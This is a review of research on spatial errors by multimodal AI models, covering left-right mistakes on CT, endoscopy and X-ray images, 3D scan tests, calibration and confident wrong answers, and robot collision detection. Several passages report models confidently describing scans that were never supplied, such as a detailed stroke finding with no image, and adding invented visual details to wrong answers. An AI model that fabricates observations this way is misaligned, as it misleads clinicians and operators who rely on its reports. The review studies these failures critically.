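Suppose a training set asks whether the liver is on the patient's right, and one patient in 1,000 has reversed organs. A model that ignores the scans can be correct 99.9% of the time, and using them would reduce its loss by at most 0.011 bits per answer. If the question instead asked which side of the picture the liver is on, and half the slices were mirrored, using the image could reduce the loss by a full bit, about 90 times as much. Training on ordinary scans therefore does little to make a model use them to locate the liver, and adding more such scans would not change that.

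For 46.1% of questions across ten domains in the same paper, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. The problem varies greatly by domain. Supplying the image raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points in one domain and by 77.3 in another.

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes a similar problem in language models generally, which often stick to a learned pattern after the context has changed. Some researchers it cites attribute this to next-word training, which rewards completing familiar patterns over deliberate reasoning. Others point out that the models learn passively from text, without the physical experience through which people develop basic cognitive skills. Most of this evidence comes from text tasks, so it makes the explanation more plausible for images but does not establish it.

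The evidence is more direct for medical images. Wolf and colleagues tested whether models rely on usual anatomy in CT slices and concluded that they do.

### What a flat image leaves out

A photograph does not fully determine depth. For a simple camera with focal length f, an object of height S at distance d has an image of height

s = fS / d.

A 10 cm cup one metre away and a 20 cm vase two metres away look equally tall. People resolve such cases with other cues, such as shadows, overlap and the known size of objects, and a model has to do the same.

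Some of these cues are shortcuts that fail in predictable ways. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) describes the tendency to treat whatever is higher in the image as farther away. This works for objects on the same floor. But a cup on a high shelf beside a robot may appear higher in the image than a box at the far end of the room, and a model following the rule would judge the cup farther away.

*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested eleven models on rendered scenes and on photographs with measured depth. Accuracy dropped sharply when an object's size or height in the image suggested the wrong answer, and the models' answers followed the misleading cue. A probe could still recover the correct depth order from the models' representations of the two objects, and strengthening that information shifted the answers. A model can therefore represent depth correctly from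 a flat image and still give the wrong answer.

*Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Five multimodal models performed at chance when a picture contained only one or two depth cues. Depth Anything V2, a model built only to estimate depth, outperformed them on real images and when there were more cues. Since it received the same pictures, their lack of a third dimension cannot explain all of the multimodal models' errors.

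The flatness of an image is even less relevant to left-right errors on a CT slice, because the slice shows both organs side by side. It matters more for a frontal chest X-ray, where a tube in front of the lung can look much like one behind it.

### Why a wrong answer sounds sure

Models generate likely words, and medical reports usually state the side of a finding without hedging, so a model is likely to do the same whether or not it has located the finding. The probability it assigns to the word "right" can also be misleading. If nearly every liver in the training data was on the patient's right, a high probability may reflect that pattern rather than the scan.

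In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case by removing the image. They wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, brain scans, birds and licence plates. They sent the questions without the pictures to models from several developers, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They then used GPT-5 to check whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed doubt, and counted any reply that did neither as a "mirage".

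On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. The rate rose to 90–100% for most models when the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. In one reply, Gemini 3 Pro described a large stroke in the left side of the brain and named the artery's territory and the type of MRI scan, although there was no scan.

The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-5 was both a judge and one of the models tested. The rates also come from tests run through the developers' programming interfaces. In the ordinary chat apps, the models noticed the missing image more often, but this advantage seemed to disappear when the message said it had an attachment. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so the rates may be different now. The result still shows that a detailed, confident description is not evidence that a model has used an image.

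Asadi and colleagues also gave four models six standard image and video tests with the pictures removed. The models kept 70–80% of their normal scores on average. This figure includes correct guesses, so it makes the problem look worse than it is. On a yes-or-no test, a model that normally scores 80% would keep 63% of its score by guessing at random. But GPT-5.1 scored lower in most categories when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. When it was not told, it may have been using patterns in the questions that it did not use when openly guessing.

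In the most striking result, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. It ranked first on held-out questions, ahead of every leading multimodal model, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Although ReXVQA includes questions about location, a high score on it does not establish that a model can find anything on an X-ray. Because the small model was trained on the test's own style of question, its success is evidence of a flaw in the test but does not show that the other models ignored the images.

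The team then removed every question that any of three leading models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions in three tests. On one of these, a microscopy test, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The procedure also removes questions that a model answered correctly by luck, so part of the fall comes from how the questions were selected.

### When confidence can reveal an error

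A model's stated confidence is useful only if it has some connection with accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model departs from this. The tester sorts n answers into groups B₁, …, B_M according to their stated confidence and calculates

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

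Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in a group, acc(Bₘ) is the share that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average stated confidence. The result is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 left-right questions with 95% confidence each time and gets 510 right. All the answers fall into one group, so

ECE = (1,000 / 1,000) × |0.51 − 0.95| = 0.44,

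or 44 percentage points. A reader who trusted the stated confidence would expect 50 errors, but there are 490.

The developer could remove this gap by making the model state 51% every time. Its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use the stated confidence to tell which answers were wrong. A hospital or robot operator who wants to withhold doubtful answers needs the confidence to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

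Suppose the operator accepts only answers above some confidence threshold. If a is the model's overall accuracy, r the share of right answers above the threshold and w the share of wrong answers above it, the accuracy of the accepted answers is

ar / (ar + (1 − a)w).

A confidence threshold raises accuracy among accepted answers only if a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones passes it. For example, suppose a model gives 510 right answers and 490 wrong ones. If 90% of each group passes, the operator accepts 459 right answers and 441 wrong ones, and accuracy stays at 51%. If 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones pass, accuracy rises to 76%, although the operator still accepts 147 wrong answers.

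Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, measured this separation for 34 language models on 200 text-only, multiple-choice radiology questions. The researchers leave open whether the results extend to images. They measured confidence by how consistently a model chose the same option when asked the same question repeatedly. This score measures stability rather than the probability of being right, so it does not give an ECE.

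When the models answered without outside evidence, their average confidence was 94.9% on right answers and 87.8% on wrong answers that could lead to serious harm. These high-risk errors made up 12.0% of all answers. A filter that rejected answers below 80% confidence would have missed two-thirds of these errors (8.0% of all answers).

Greater accuracy did not reliably reduce confident errors. In one comparison, the models first received a single set of reference material, then a report produced through several rounds of searching and reasoning. Accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.1%, but confident high-risk errors also rose, from 5.7% to 8.0%. Giving the models short explanations written by clinicians who knew the correct answers reduced these errors to 1.6%, but a hospital could not reproduce this best case for a new patient. The high-risk errors that remained still had an average confidence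 of 85.4%.

The study by Wind and colleagues does not establish that increasing a model's size raises the risk of confident errors, although Yesil (2026) presents it as evidence for this in *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology*. The models differed in training data and design as well as size, and Wind and colleagues call their analysis of size purely descriptive. They did find that more accurate models tended to be more confident when wrong, by 0.4 points for each extra point of accuracy. But more accurate models also make fewer errors, so they could still make fewer confident errors overall.

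## What spatial errors do models make on medical scans?

The best-documented error is answering left-right questions from textbook anatomy instead of from the scan. GPT-4o did this on CT slices and seems to have done something similar on images of the stomach. A model built for chest X-rays kept marking organs on their usual side after researchers mirrored the images. Models have also scored poorly on questions about 3D scans, but one test was just as hard for clinicians. The evidence on faint findings, overlapping structures and tubes is more indirect, and some of it comes from networks that only classify images.

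### Left and right on CT slices

The clearest evidence comes from MIRP (Medical Imaging Relative Positioning), a test that Wolf and colleagues gave to four older models. They took abdominal CT scans from two public collections and outlined the organs with TotalSegmentator, which produced 4,878 slices with at least two outlined structures. For each yes-or-no question, they randomly picked two structures at least 50 pixels apart and asked whether one was above, below, left of or right of the other. The centres of the two outlines determined the correct answer, which was "yes" for half of the questions.

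The researchers also rotated and flipped the slices at random. In the prompt, they told the models what kind of picture it was and to answer from the image, not from knowledge of anatomy. They ran each experiment three times and counted unusable replies as wrong.

On plain slices, GPT-4o, Pixtral, Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro all scored about 50%. This establishes that they could not do the task, but not why. A model that guesses scores 50%, and so does a model that always sticks to the textbook. Suppose a model ignores the picture and gives the textbook answer to a share p of the left-right questions. Its accuracy is p on slices where the picture's left is the patient's left, and 1 − p on slices where the two are reversed. With equal numbers of each, its average is

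(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 50%,

whatever the value of p.

To tell the two apart, Wolf and colleagues scored the same left-right answers twice, once against the picture and once against standard anatomy.

| Model | Correct for the picture | Correct for textbook anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 75.7% |
| Pixtral | 50.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.1% | 54.7% |
| Janus Pro | 49.0% | 49.3% |

GPT-4o gave the textbook answer three times out of four, although the flips and rotations meant that standard anatomy no longer predicted the correct answer. It seems unlikely that GPT-4o was using "right" as radiologists do, to mean the patient's right. To do so, it would have had to detect which slices were mirrored, and a model that could do that should have done better on "above" and "below".

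#### The marker experiments

The researchers next placed numbers, letters or coloured dots on the two structures and mentioned them in the question, as in "Is the left kidney (A) below the stomach (B)?" A model could then answer by comparing the positions of the two markers, without recognising either organ. But the most helpful type of marker raised GPT-4o's score only to about 60% and Pixtral's to about 55%.

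Then they removed the organ names and asked, for example, "Is the letter A below the letter B?" With the same kinds of slices and markers as before, GPT-4o now scored more than 85% with letters, and Pixtral more than 75% with dots. GPT-4o could therefore compare two positions on a CT slice, but was less accurate when the questions used organ names.

This is strong evidence that the wording of a question can override what is in the picture, but weaker evidence about how organ names interfere. Wolf and colleagues compared answers with textbook anatomy only for left and right, because "above" on a CT slice could mean towards the head or towards the front of the body. On the other questions, the names may have distracted the models in another way, perhaps by making them look for an organ they could not recognise. The high score also does not mean that GPT-4o can find a pancreas, which is much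 harder to spot than a letter in a white box.

The explanation that learned anatomy misled the models does not fit all four of them. Llama 3.2 and Janus Pro stayed close to chance under both ways of scoring, so Wolf and colleagues do not apply it to those two. Both models also did poorly when the researchers put markers on blank white images, Llama 3.2 especially, so their trouble with position was more general. Pixtral did much better without the organ names, but its preference for textbook answers was slight.

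#### Objections to the test

The conference accepted the paper, but its published reviews show that one reviewer recommended rejection, partly because the paper did not test whether the models could recognise the organs. Wolf and colleagues replied that they had run such a test early on and found results consistent with the rest, but had left it out of the paper. The marker experiments address much of this objection, because a model can compare the positions of two letters without recognising anything else in the slice.

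The same reviewer complained that the paper did not link these errors to wrong diagnoses. The objection is valid, and the researchers described their work as a foundation for testing specific clinical tasks later.

Another reviewer asked whether the unusual orientations caused the errors. Wolf and colleagues replied that the models also did poorly on slices in the standard display, and that GPT-4o and Pixtral did well only in the two orientations where the picture's left matched the patient's left. This is the pattern to expect from a model that repeats textbook positions, because the standard display mirrors the patient's left and right, which makes the textbook answer wrong for the picture even when the anatomy is normal.

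For the same reason, a score of 50% on MIRP does not measure how often a model would name the wrong side in a report. Reports use the patient's frame, where the textbook answer is wrong only for unusual patients, such as those with reversed organs or, possibly, those with organs displaced by surgery or a tumour. But a tumour or fracture often has no textbook side. MIRP asks only about normal structures, so it does not test what a model does when knowledge of anatomy can't supply the answer.

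MIRP's published results cover single CT slices and general-purpose models. MedGemma-4B failed Akash and colleagues' left-right questions, which suggests that medical training does not fix such errors. There is no known MIRP score for a general-purpose model released since mid-2026, although a modular system has scored 94.1% on MIRP questions.

### Endoscopy and mirrored chest X-rays

*When Vision-Language Models Look but Don't See* (Bravo, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results from a similar experiment on images from upper endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the stomach. The test, EndoSSS-RP, has 3,678 yes-or-no questions about the relative position of two stomach surfaces, such as the front and back walls. It uses 2,796 images from 380 patients, and each image appeared in its original form, flipped and rotated.

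When the questions used anatomical names, GPT-4o scored 68% on the original images, 61% on the flipped ones and 46% on the rotated ones. When the questions used markers instead of names, it scored 87%. GPT-4o's success on the original images depended heavily on their orientation. This may matter more in endoscopy than in CT, because the endoscopic image turns whenever the doctor turns the camera.

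The two experiments are not fully independent, because Wolf worked on both and three of the four models were the same, with Gemini 2.5 Flash replacing Pixtral. But the experiments show that the effect of organ names on GPT-4o also occurs outside CT.

In *AnatomiX, an Anatomy-Aware Grounded Multimodal Large Language Model for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Hashmi, Saeed and Lippert (2026) asked models to draw a box around a named structure on a chest X-ray, then repeated the task with the X-ray mirrored. They scored the results with IoU, which RoTA-Bench also uses. IoU measures the overlap between the model's box and the correct one, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

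RadVLM, a multimodal model for chest X-rays, averaged 0.60 on normal images but 0.108 on mirrored ones. AnatomiX, the researchers' own model, scored 0.73 on normal images and 0.712 on mirrored ones.

| Structure, on mirrored X-rays | RadVLM | AnatomiX |
|---|---|---|
| Left lung | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Right lung | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Left collarbone | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Aortic arch | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Heart | 0.59 | 0.79 |
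| Spine | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Abdominal cavity | 0.81 | 0.84 |

On mirrored images, RadVLM failed on structures that change sides but mostly succeeded on large ones near the middle, such as the spine and abdomen. It evidently kept placing the left lung where it usually appears. If mirroring had only made the images harder to read, RadVLM should have struggled with the spine and abdomen too.

AnatomiX locates 36 structures before it answers the question. Hashmi and colleagues removed the side markers from some mirrored X-rays by hand. In their examples, AnatomiX still found the right places, so it seems to identify structures by their appearance. They report no loss of performance on mirrored images, and the average score supports this, but the score for the right collarbone fell from 0.75 to 0.38. The two collarbones look much the same, so the model may still have relied partly on where each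 one usually appears.

Whether RadVLM's answer is wrong depends on why the image is mirrored. If someone flipped the file, RadVLM marks the wrong lung. But if the patient has situs inversus and the display is standard, RadVLM's box would be correct, and a model that relied on the shape of the anatomy could name the wrong side. In the experiment, RadVLM followed a fixed rule about sides and AnatomiX mostly didn't, but neither approach is safe for every patient.

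### Position, size and volume in 3D scans

A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices, and many clinical decisions depend on measurements across the stack. In *Beyond Medical Diagnostics*, Trinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on this with SpatialMed, a set of 31,253 questions about 2,375 scans. They describe the scans as CT, but the brain images come from BraTS, an MRI collection.

Software calculated the answers from outlines of organs and tumours. For the 8,864 multiple-choice questions, the team tried to remove those that a model could answer from general knowledge. Three language models attempted each question without the scan, and the team dropped it if at least two answered correctly. Three radiologists then reviewed the remaining questions. Models that accept 3D input received the whole scan, and the rest received three slices through the relevant structure, taken from different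 directions.

The table shows a selection of the results. Chance level is 25%.

| Model | Direction | Extent and shape | Volume range | Comparing sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 73.8% | 54.1% | 55.3% | 55.9% |
| Med3DVLM (3D input) | 71.1% | 55.2% | 41.4% | 54.7% |
| HealthGPT-XL32 | 57.8% | 70.0% | 55.4% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.8% | 47.1% | 31.9% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.5% | 51.0% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

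These direction scores are far above chance, which seems to conflict with MIRP. The most likely reason is that SpatialMed does not flip or rotate its scans, so a model can still use what it has learned about the usual layout of the body. The filter removed only questions that two fairly general language models could answer, and LLaVA-Med, which has medical training, may know more anatomy than they do. SpatialMed's scores therefore reflect both how well a model reads the scan and how well it knows where organs usually are.

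Some low scores also probably have little to do with space. HuatuoGPT-Vision averaged 1.7% on the multiple-choice questions, and M3D scored 0.1% on direction, when random guessing would have scored about 25%. Trinh and colleagues attribute HuatuoGPT-Vision's result to poor spatial understanding. But the scoring accepted only exact matches, so it is more likely that these models did not give their answers in the required form.

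The researchers also conclude that medical training is necessary but not sufficient. The two models with the highest averages, HealthGPT-XL32 (62.4%) and LLaVA-Med (56.7%), both have medical training. But InternVL3.5-30B, which doesn't, averaged 52.7%, slightly more than the medically trained MedGemma-4B (52.3%). Medical training seems to help in some cases, but a model clearly doesn't need it to get a middling score. GPT-5.4, the newest of the large commercial models tested, averaged 39.2%.

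GPT-5.4 did best when models had to state a volume as a number, but its score of 41.1 out of 100 is hard to interpret. Trinh and colleagues describe strict thresholds of 1% to 10%, which suggests that an estimate had to be within 10% of the true volume to earn any credit. If so, 41.1 would be a fairly good result for judging a volume by eye. However, their printed formula would give full credit to an estimate that was 85% too low, which would make 41.1 a very poor result. The test also has no human scores for comparison.

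*NeuroQA* (Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues, 2026) does include human scores, which change the interpretation of the models' results. Its 56,953 questions cover 3D brain MRI scans from 12,977 people. Some are about where a lesion is or whether a structure is enlarged, while others are about the patient's diagnosis, age or symptom severity.

On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models, with 47.5%. GPT-5.2 scored 46.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 42.0%, while random guessing would score 39.5%. A rule that ignored the scan and always gave the most common answer to each type of question scored 49.4%.

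This result alone does not show that the models gained almost nothing from the scans. Two clinicians, a radiology resident and a neurosurgery resident, averaged only 48.9% on a sample of the same questions. On the 11 questions about location, one got three right and the other got six, and they gave the same answer to only four. Many of NeuroQA's correct answers come from software measurements or clinical records, which a person cannot always work out by looking at the scan. The simple rule also had an advantage over the models and the clinicians, because it was based on which answers were most common.

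NeuroQA provides little evidence about spatial perception. It aligns every brain to a standard template, which makes the scans easier to compare but leaves no variation in orientation. A model could depend entirely on the usual orientation without its score showing it.

### Finding the disease or its usual place

Diseases also tend to appear in particular places. An enlarged heart is always in the middle of the chest, and fluid around the lungs tends to collect at the bottom when the patient is upright. A model with the correct diagnosis could often be right about the location by pointing to the typical spot.

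In *Beyond Diagnosis*, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026) asked models to locate diseases on chest X-rays. GPT-4 performed well on diseases with a fixed location but struggled with those that can appear in different places. MedGemma did worst on every disease, although it improved after seeing a few examples. GPT-4's results fit a reliance on typical positions but don't prove it, because a fixed location may also go with a larger or clearer target, such as the heart.

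An audit by the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared heatmaps from MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5 more directly with regions marked by radiologists. Heatmaps are coloured overlays meant to show which parts of an image a model used. The audit also compared them with anatomical templates, which are based on averaged data rather than the individual X-ray.

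According to a Russian summary, *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты*, the heatmaps were no more accurate than the templates on typical cases. This result alone does not show that the models were following a template, because a model that finds a disease in its usual place and a model that assumes it is there will point to the same spot. Atypical cases are more informative. In those cases, the heatmaps from MAIRA-2 and MedGemma followed the image, while those from the two LLaVA models did not.

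The audit's principal investigator, Syed Faizan, suggested that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* reports that removing the diagnostic information made the heatmaps less accurate, which supports his suggestion. Two radiologists who judged 124 cases preferred MedGemma's heatmaps, possibly because a broader highlight includes surrounding tissue that a radiologist would want to check, although MAIRA-2's overlapped more with the marked regions. Neither account gives the overlap scores, so the size of these differences is unclear.

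Studies of how well models locate disease on scans should routinely compare them with a template. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) cites earlier research on ordinary photographs in which a box in a fixed position competed strongly with methods for locating objects. The paper also notes that a single radiologist drew each of the 984 disease boxes in one chest X-ray benchmark after seeing the name of the disease. The boxes may therefore be biased towards where the radiologist expected to find it.

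Heatmaps meant to show which parts of an image a model used may not do so accurately. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested this by covering small patches of chest X-rays and recording which ones changed a model's answer. Accurate heatmaps would have been brightest over those patches. In three versions of MedGemma-4B, however, the correlation between a patch's brightness and the effect of covering it was slightly negative, from −0.05 to −0.17. The heatmaps also overlapped with the regions radiologists had marked no better than with shifted or random regions, and no heatmap method placed more than 22% of its highlighting inside the radiologists' outlines.

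One model in the same study, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer with or without the X-ray 99.1% of the time, so its heatmaps could hardly explain its answers. A heatmap's position does not prove whether a model located the disease correctly. The Hyderabad audit is good evidence about heatmaps, which some products might offer to doctors as explanations, but only indirect evidence about spatial errors in models' answers. Asking models for a box or a side, as Gosai et al. and Hashmi et al. did, is a better way to find those errors.

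### Separating a finding from its background

The tests so far mostly check whether a model can tell where something is on a scan. The model also has to detect it, even when it is faint or lies behind a rib or a tube.

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is a good example of a low-contrast finding. Air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and the main sign on an X-ray is often a thin line at the edge of the lung. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 6,048 items from a public collection of chest X-rays. Two of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-7B, did not report a pneumothorax in any of the 432 X-rays labelled as showing one.

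On one of these X-rays, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B both answered "yes" and described the line. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered "no" and added that the lungs appeared fully inflated. It supported its answer with a visual detail, as models did for the missing images in Asadi and colleagues' experiment.

Faint lines alone can't explain zero "yes" answers out of 432, since some collapsed lungs are obvious. The two models probably had a strong tendency to answer "no" to this question, whatever the X-ray showed. Their vision may also be poor, but a tester can't tell when every answer is "no". Software assigned the collection's labels by searching radiology reports, so incorrect labels could account for a few of the cases, but not all of them.

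Networks that only classify X-rays show a clearer difference between obvious and faint findings. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) checked whether the brightest point of a heatmap fell inside the region that radiologists had marked. For DenseNet-121, the point fell inside the region for 96.4% of enlarged hearts in one collection, but for only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening, a subtle change in the lining of the lung, in another. For ViT-B/16, the point never fell inside the marked region for a pneumothorax in the first collection.

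On 520 findings from a third collection, DenseNet-121's brightest point was in the right region 57.5% of the time and ViT-B/16's was 38.1% of the time. Radiologists who marked the most representative point succeeded 88.8% of the time, so the task was feasible. An enlarged heart is big and predictably placed, so a bright point near the centre of the picture would often fall on it by chance. The differences between findings therefore reflect size and position as well as contrast.

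Tubes, wires and implanted devices also clutter scans. In Tripathi and colleagues' example, a catheter was mistaken for an EKG lead. Both are thin, bright lines that a reader can tell apart only by following their course. Hardware can also draw attention away from the disease. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) describes software that combines a chest X-ray with clinical text to rate how urgent a case is. A radiologist graded 116 of its heatmaps on a five-point scale, giving the lowest grade to any that centred on unrelated anatomy or hardware.

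A heatmap centred on hardware could mean that the network failed to separate the disease from the device in front of it. It could also reflect a shortcut. Very ill patients tend to have more tubes and wires, so a network trained to judge urgency may learn to use the hardware itself as a sign of severe illness. Sharper images would not correct this shortcut, because the network already detects the device.

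None of these experiments isolates figure-ground discrimination in a multimodal model. An experiment that did would show the same lesion or tube against a plain background and a cluttered one, as the tests with dots and camouflaged shapes do. If a model succeeded on the plain version and failed on the cluttered one, the background would be the cause. The evidence so far makes it reasonable to suspect that models miss faint and overlapping findings, but it doesn't show how often.

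### Results from models released in 2026

Some newer models have been tested on radiology, but not on judging position. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports on RadLE 2.0, which tested 16 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, on 200 cases. The models had to name the diagnosis and rate their confidence from 0 to 4, and they could answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

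Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Models with medical training were among those that attempted nearly every case and were often confidently wrong.

These results suggest that newer models have become much better at naming diseases, while their confidence remains a problem. But a model can name a disease correctly and still put it on the wrong side. In a 2026 comparison of five models on a single CT scan, one model placed a stroke on the wrong side. One scan is not enough to estimate how common this mistake is, and a test that scores only the diagnosis would not count it.

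## What spatial errors do models make when they guide or monitor robots?

Multimodal models often fail to recognise that a robot has hit the furniture. Models that control robots often move towards the wrong object when given a new instruction in a familiar scene. In simulation, three 2026 models correctly labelled only about a fifth of the collisions between a robot and its surroundings. The success rates of several controllers fell from above 90% on standard simulated tasks to below 20% after a camera moved. Physical trials are fewer and smaller. In some, controllers had similar trouble after a camera moved, but in others GPT-6 Astra did well on tabletop tasks.

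### Can a model tell when a robot hits something?

Wang and colleagues tested collision grounding with TouchSafeBench, which they built in a simulator of furnished homes. In each episode, a four-legged robot either follows a walking person or moves objects in the same space as the person. The 2,940 episodes cover every combination of 49 scenes, two activities, three simulated people and ten random set-ups. At every step, the simulator recorded whether the robot was touching the person or its surroundings, so nobody had to judge contact from the images to determine the correct answers.

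The models did two tasks, each with 450 clips of images from three moments. In the current-state task, the model chose between "safe", "collision with the surroundings" and "collision with the person". In the early-warning task, it judged whether either kind of collision was about to happen, meaning within about a second for the surroundings and two-thirds of a second for the person. Each answer was correct for a third of the clips. Some of the collision-free clips were near misses, in which the robot came within 1.5 metres of the person.

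The main score is Macro-F1, which prevents a model from doing well by favouring one answer. For each answer, precision (P) is how often the model is right when it gives that answer, and recall (R) is the share of the clips with that correct answer that the model finds. The two combine into

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and Macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 scores. A model that always answered "safe" would have an accuracy of 33% but a Macro-F1 of only 17%, because it would score 50% for "safe" and zero for both kinds of collision. GPT-5.5's best result averages F1 scores of 52.9% for "safe", 43.1% for the surroundings and 72.6% for the person, which gives 56.2%.

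In the table, "two cameras" means one on the robot's arm and one on the person's head. "Four cameras" adds two outside views.

| Viewer | Current state, two cameras | Current state, four cameras | Early warning, four cameras | False alarms on near misses, four cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.9% | 56.2% | 47.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.8% | 51.2% | 48.9% | 70.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 49.6% | 46.3% | 40.8% | 34.0% |
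| Human expert | 58.3% | 74.1% | 75.3% | 22.2% |

The models did worst on collisions with the surroundings. Averaged across set-ups, they correctly labelled 21.5% of these clips in the current-state task, compared with 39% of collisions with the person and more than 75% of safe clips. In one collision, a wall filled the arm camera's view, but the model discounted it because the robot's body was behind the camera. In other clips, the models treated overlapping or bending surfaces as necessary for a collision. When a collision with the surroundings was imminent, about half of the errors were warnings about the person instead.

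The expert also found these collisions hard, with an F1 score of 34.2% when using two cameras, slightly below the scores of all three models. No camera showed the robot's whole body, and light contact often left no visible trace, so part of the difficulty came from the images. But the two outside views raised the expert's score to 60.2%, while no model exceeded 46.4%. The models therefore made much less use of the extra evidence. This comparison depends on a single expert, who saw the two conditions in a fixed order and may have improved with practice.

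GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also raised false alarms on most near misses. A robot that stopped at every false alarm would be of little use around people. Gemini Robotics-ER, which has extra training for robotics, raised far fewer false alarms, but it was also worse at warning of real collisions with the person. It gave fewer warnings overall and was not better at telling collisions from near misses.

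Rewording the prompt made little difference. On a smaller set of clips, the best of three alternative prompts raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 3.3 points, which could be due to chance. The models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the newest models may do better.

#### Why depth images did not reliably help

A depth image records how far each visible surface is from the camera. Using depth images instead of ordinary images lowered GPT-5.5's F1 score for collisions with the surroundings from 34.7% to 14.0%, and using both together raised it from 34.7% to only 37.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its best early warnings with colour-coded depth images, but the gain of about three points was within the margin of error.

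The likely reason is that contact depends on the distance from the robot's body, not from the camera. If S is the set of visible surface points and B the set of points on the robot's body, the clearance is

c = min ‖T(x) − b‖, for x in S and b in B,

where T converts positions from the camera's frame to the robot's. The depth image supplies S. To find c, a model also needs T and B, but the prompt contained only the robot's length and width and a rough description of where the arm camera was. Wang and colleagues suggest drawing the robot's footprint onto the images, which would help to test this explanation, but they have not tried it.

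An overhead map cut GPT-5.5's false alarms to 34% but lowered its current-state score to 37.3%. A map shows whether the robot and person are on a collision course, but often doesn't show whether the robot is touching a cabinet.

#### Results from real recordings

To check whether the simulated images had caused the errors, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 real recordings of a wheeled robot moving among people. Motion capture had measured the true distances. The recordings contain no collisions, so the model had to judge whether the robot was within one metre of the person wearing the camera, or soon would be. Each task had 50 clips.

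GPT-5.5 scored 52% when judging the current distance, where guessing would score 50%, and raised false alarms on 10 of 12 near misses. Its distance estimates were bad, with a correlation of only 0.24 with the true distances, but it applied the one-metre rule to them correctly on 49 of 50 clips. It did better at early warning, scoring 66%, possibly because the images were further apart in time and showed the robot's approach more clearly.

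Wang and colleagues conclude that the failures carry over to the real world. That seems right for distance and near misses, although the sample is small and covers only one model. But the recordings could not show whether models also miss real collisions with the surroundings, which was their worst failure in simulation.

### Can a general-purpose model operate a robot?

A general-purpose model can also control a robot by calling software tools, for example to move an arm to given coordinates. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (Yuan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 42 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 46.7%, compared with 13.9% for the best specialised robot model tested. The paper also identified four types of recurring failure across thirteen general-purpose models.

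| Failure | Example | Error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Visual understanding | Mistaking an upside-down cup for an upright one | 12–24% of trials for older Qwen models; none for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Spatial grounding | Picking pixels in two views that show different points | 31.5% of tool calls for GPT-6.1 Sol, the lowest rate |
| Geometry code | Reversing a conversion between coordinate frames | 47–82% of calculations for older Qwen models; none for GPT-6.1 Sol |
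| Embodied reasoning | Failing to turn the wrist to suit a grasp | 26.2% for a GLM model on pick-and-place tasks |

Spatial grounding remained a problem even for models that had almost eliminated basic visual mistakes and coding errors. To locate a cup's handle, for example, a model picks the pixel that shows it in each of several camera views. A triangulation tool then calculates the 3D point X that best fits these pixels and projects it back into each view. The error in view i is

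eᵢ = ‖xᵢ − Pᵢ(X)‖,

where xᵢ is the pixel the model picked and Pᵢ(X) is where the calculated point would appear. If the pixels show different parts of the cup, no single point fits them all and the errors are large. The tool then rejects the call, and the researchers count a spatial-grounding failure.

The tool catches these errors before the arm moves, and the model can try again, so GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of 31.5% is not the share of tasks it failed. The count also leaves out some errors. For example, if a model picks the handle of the wrong cup in every view, the pixels agree and the tool accepts them.

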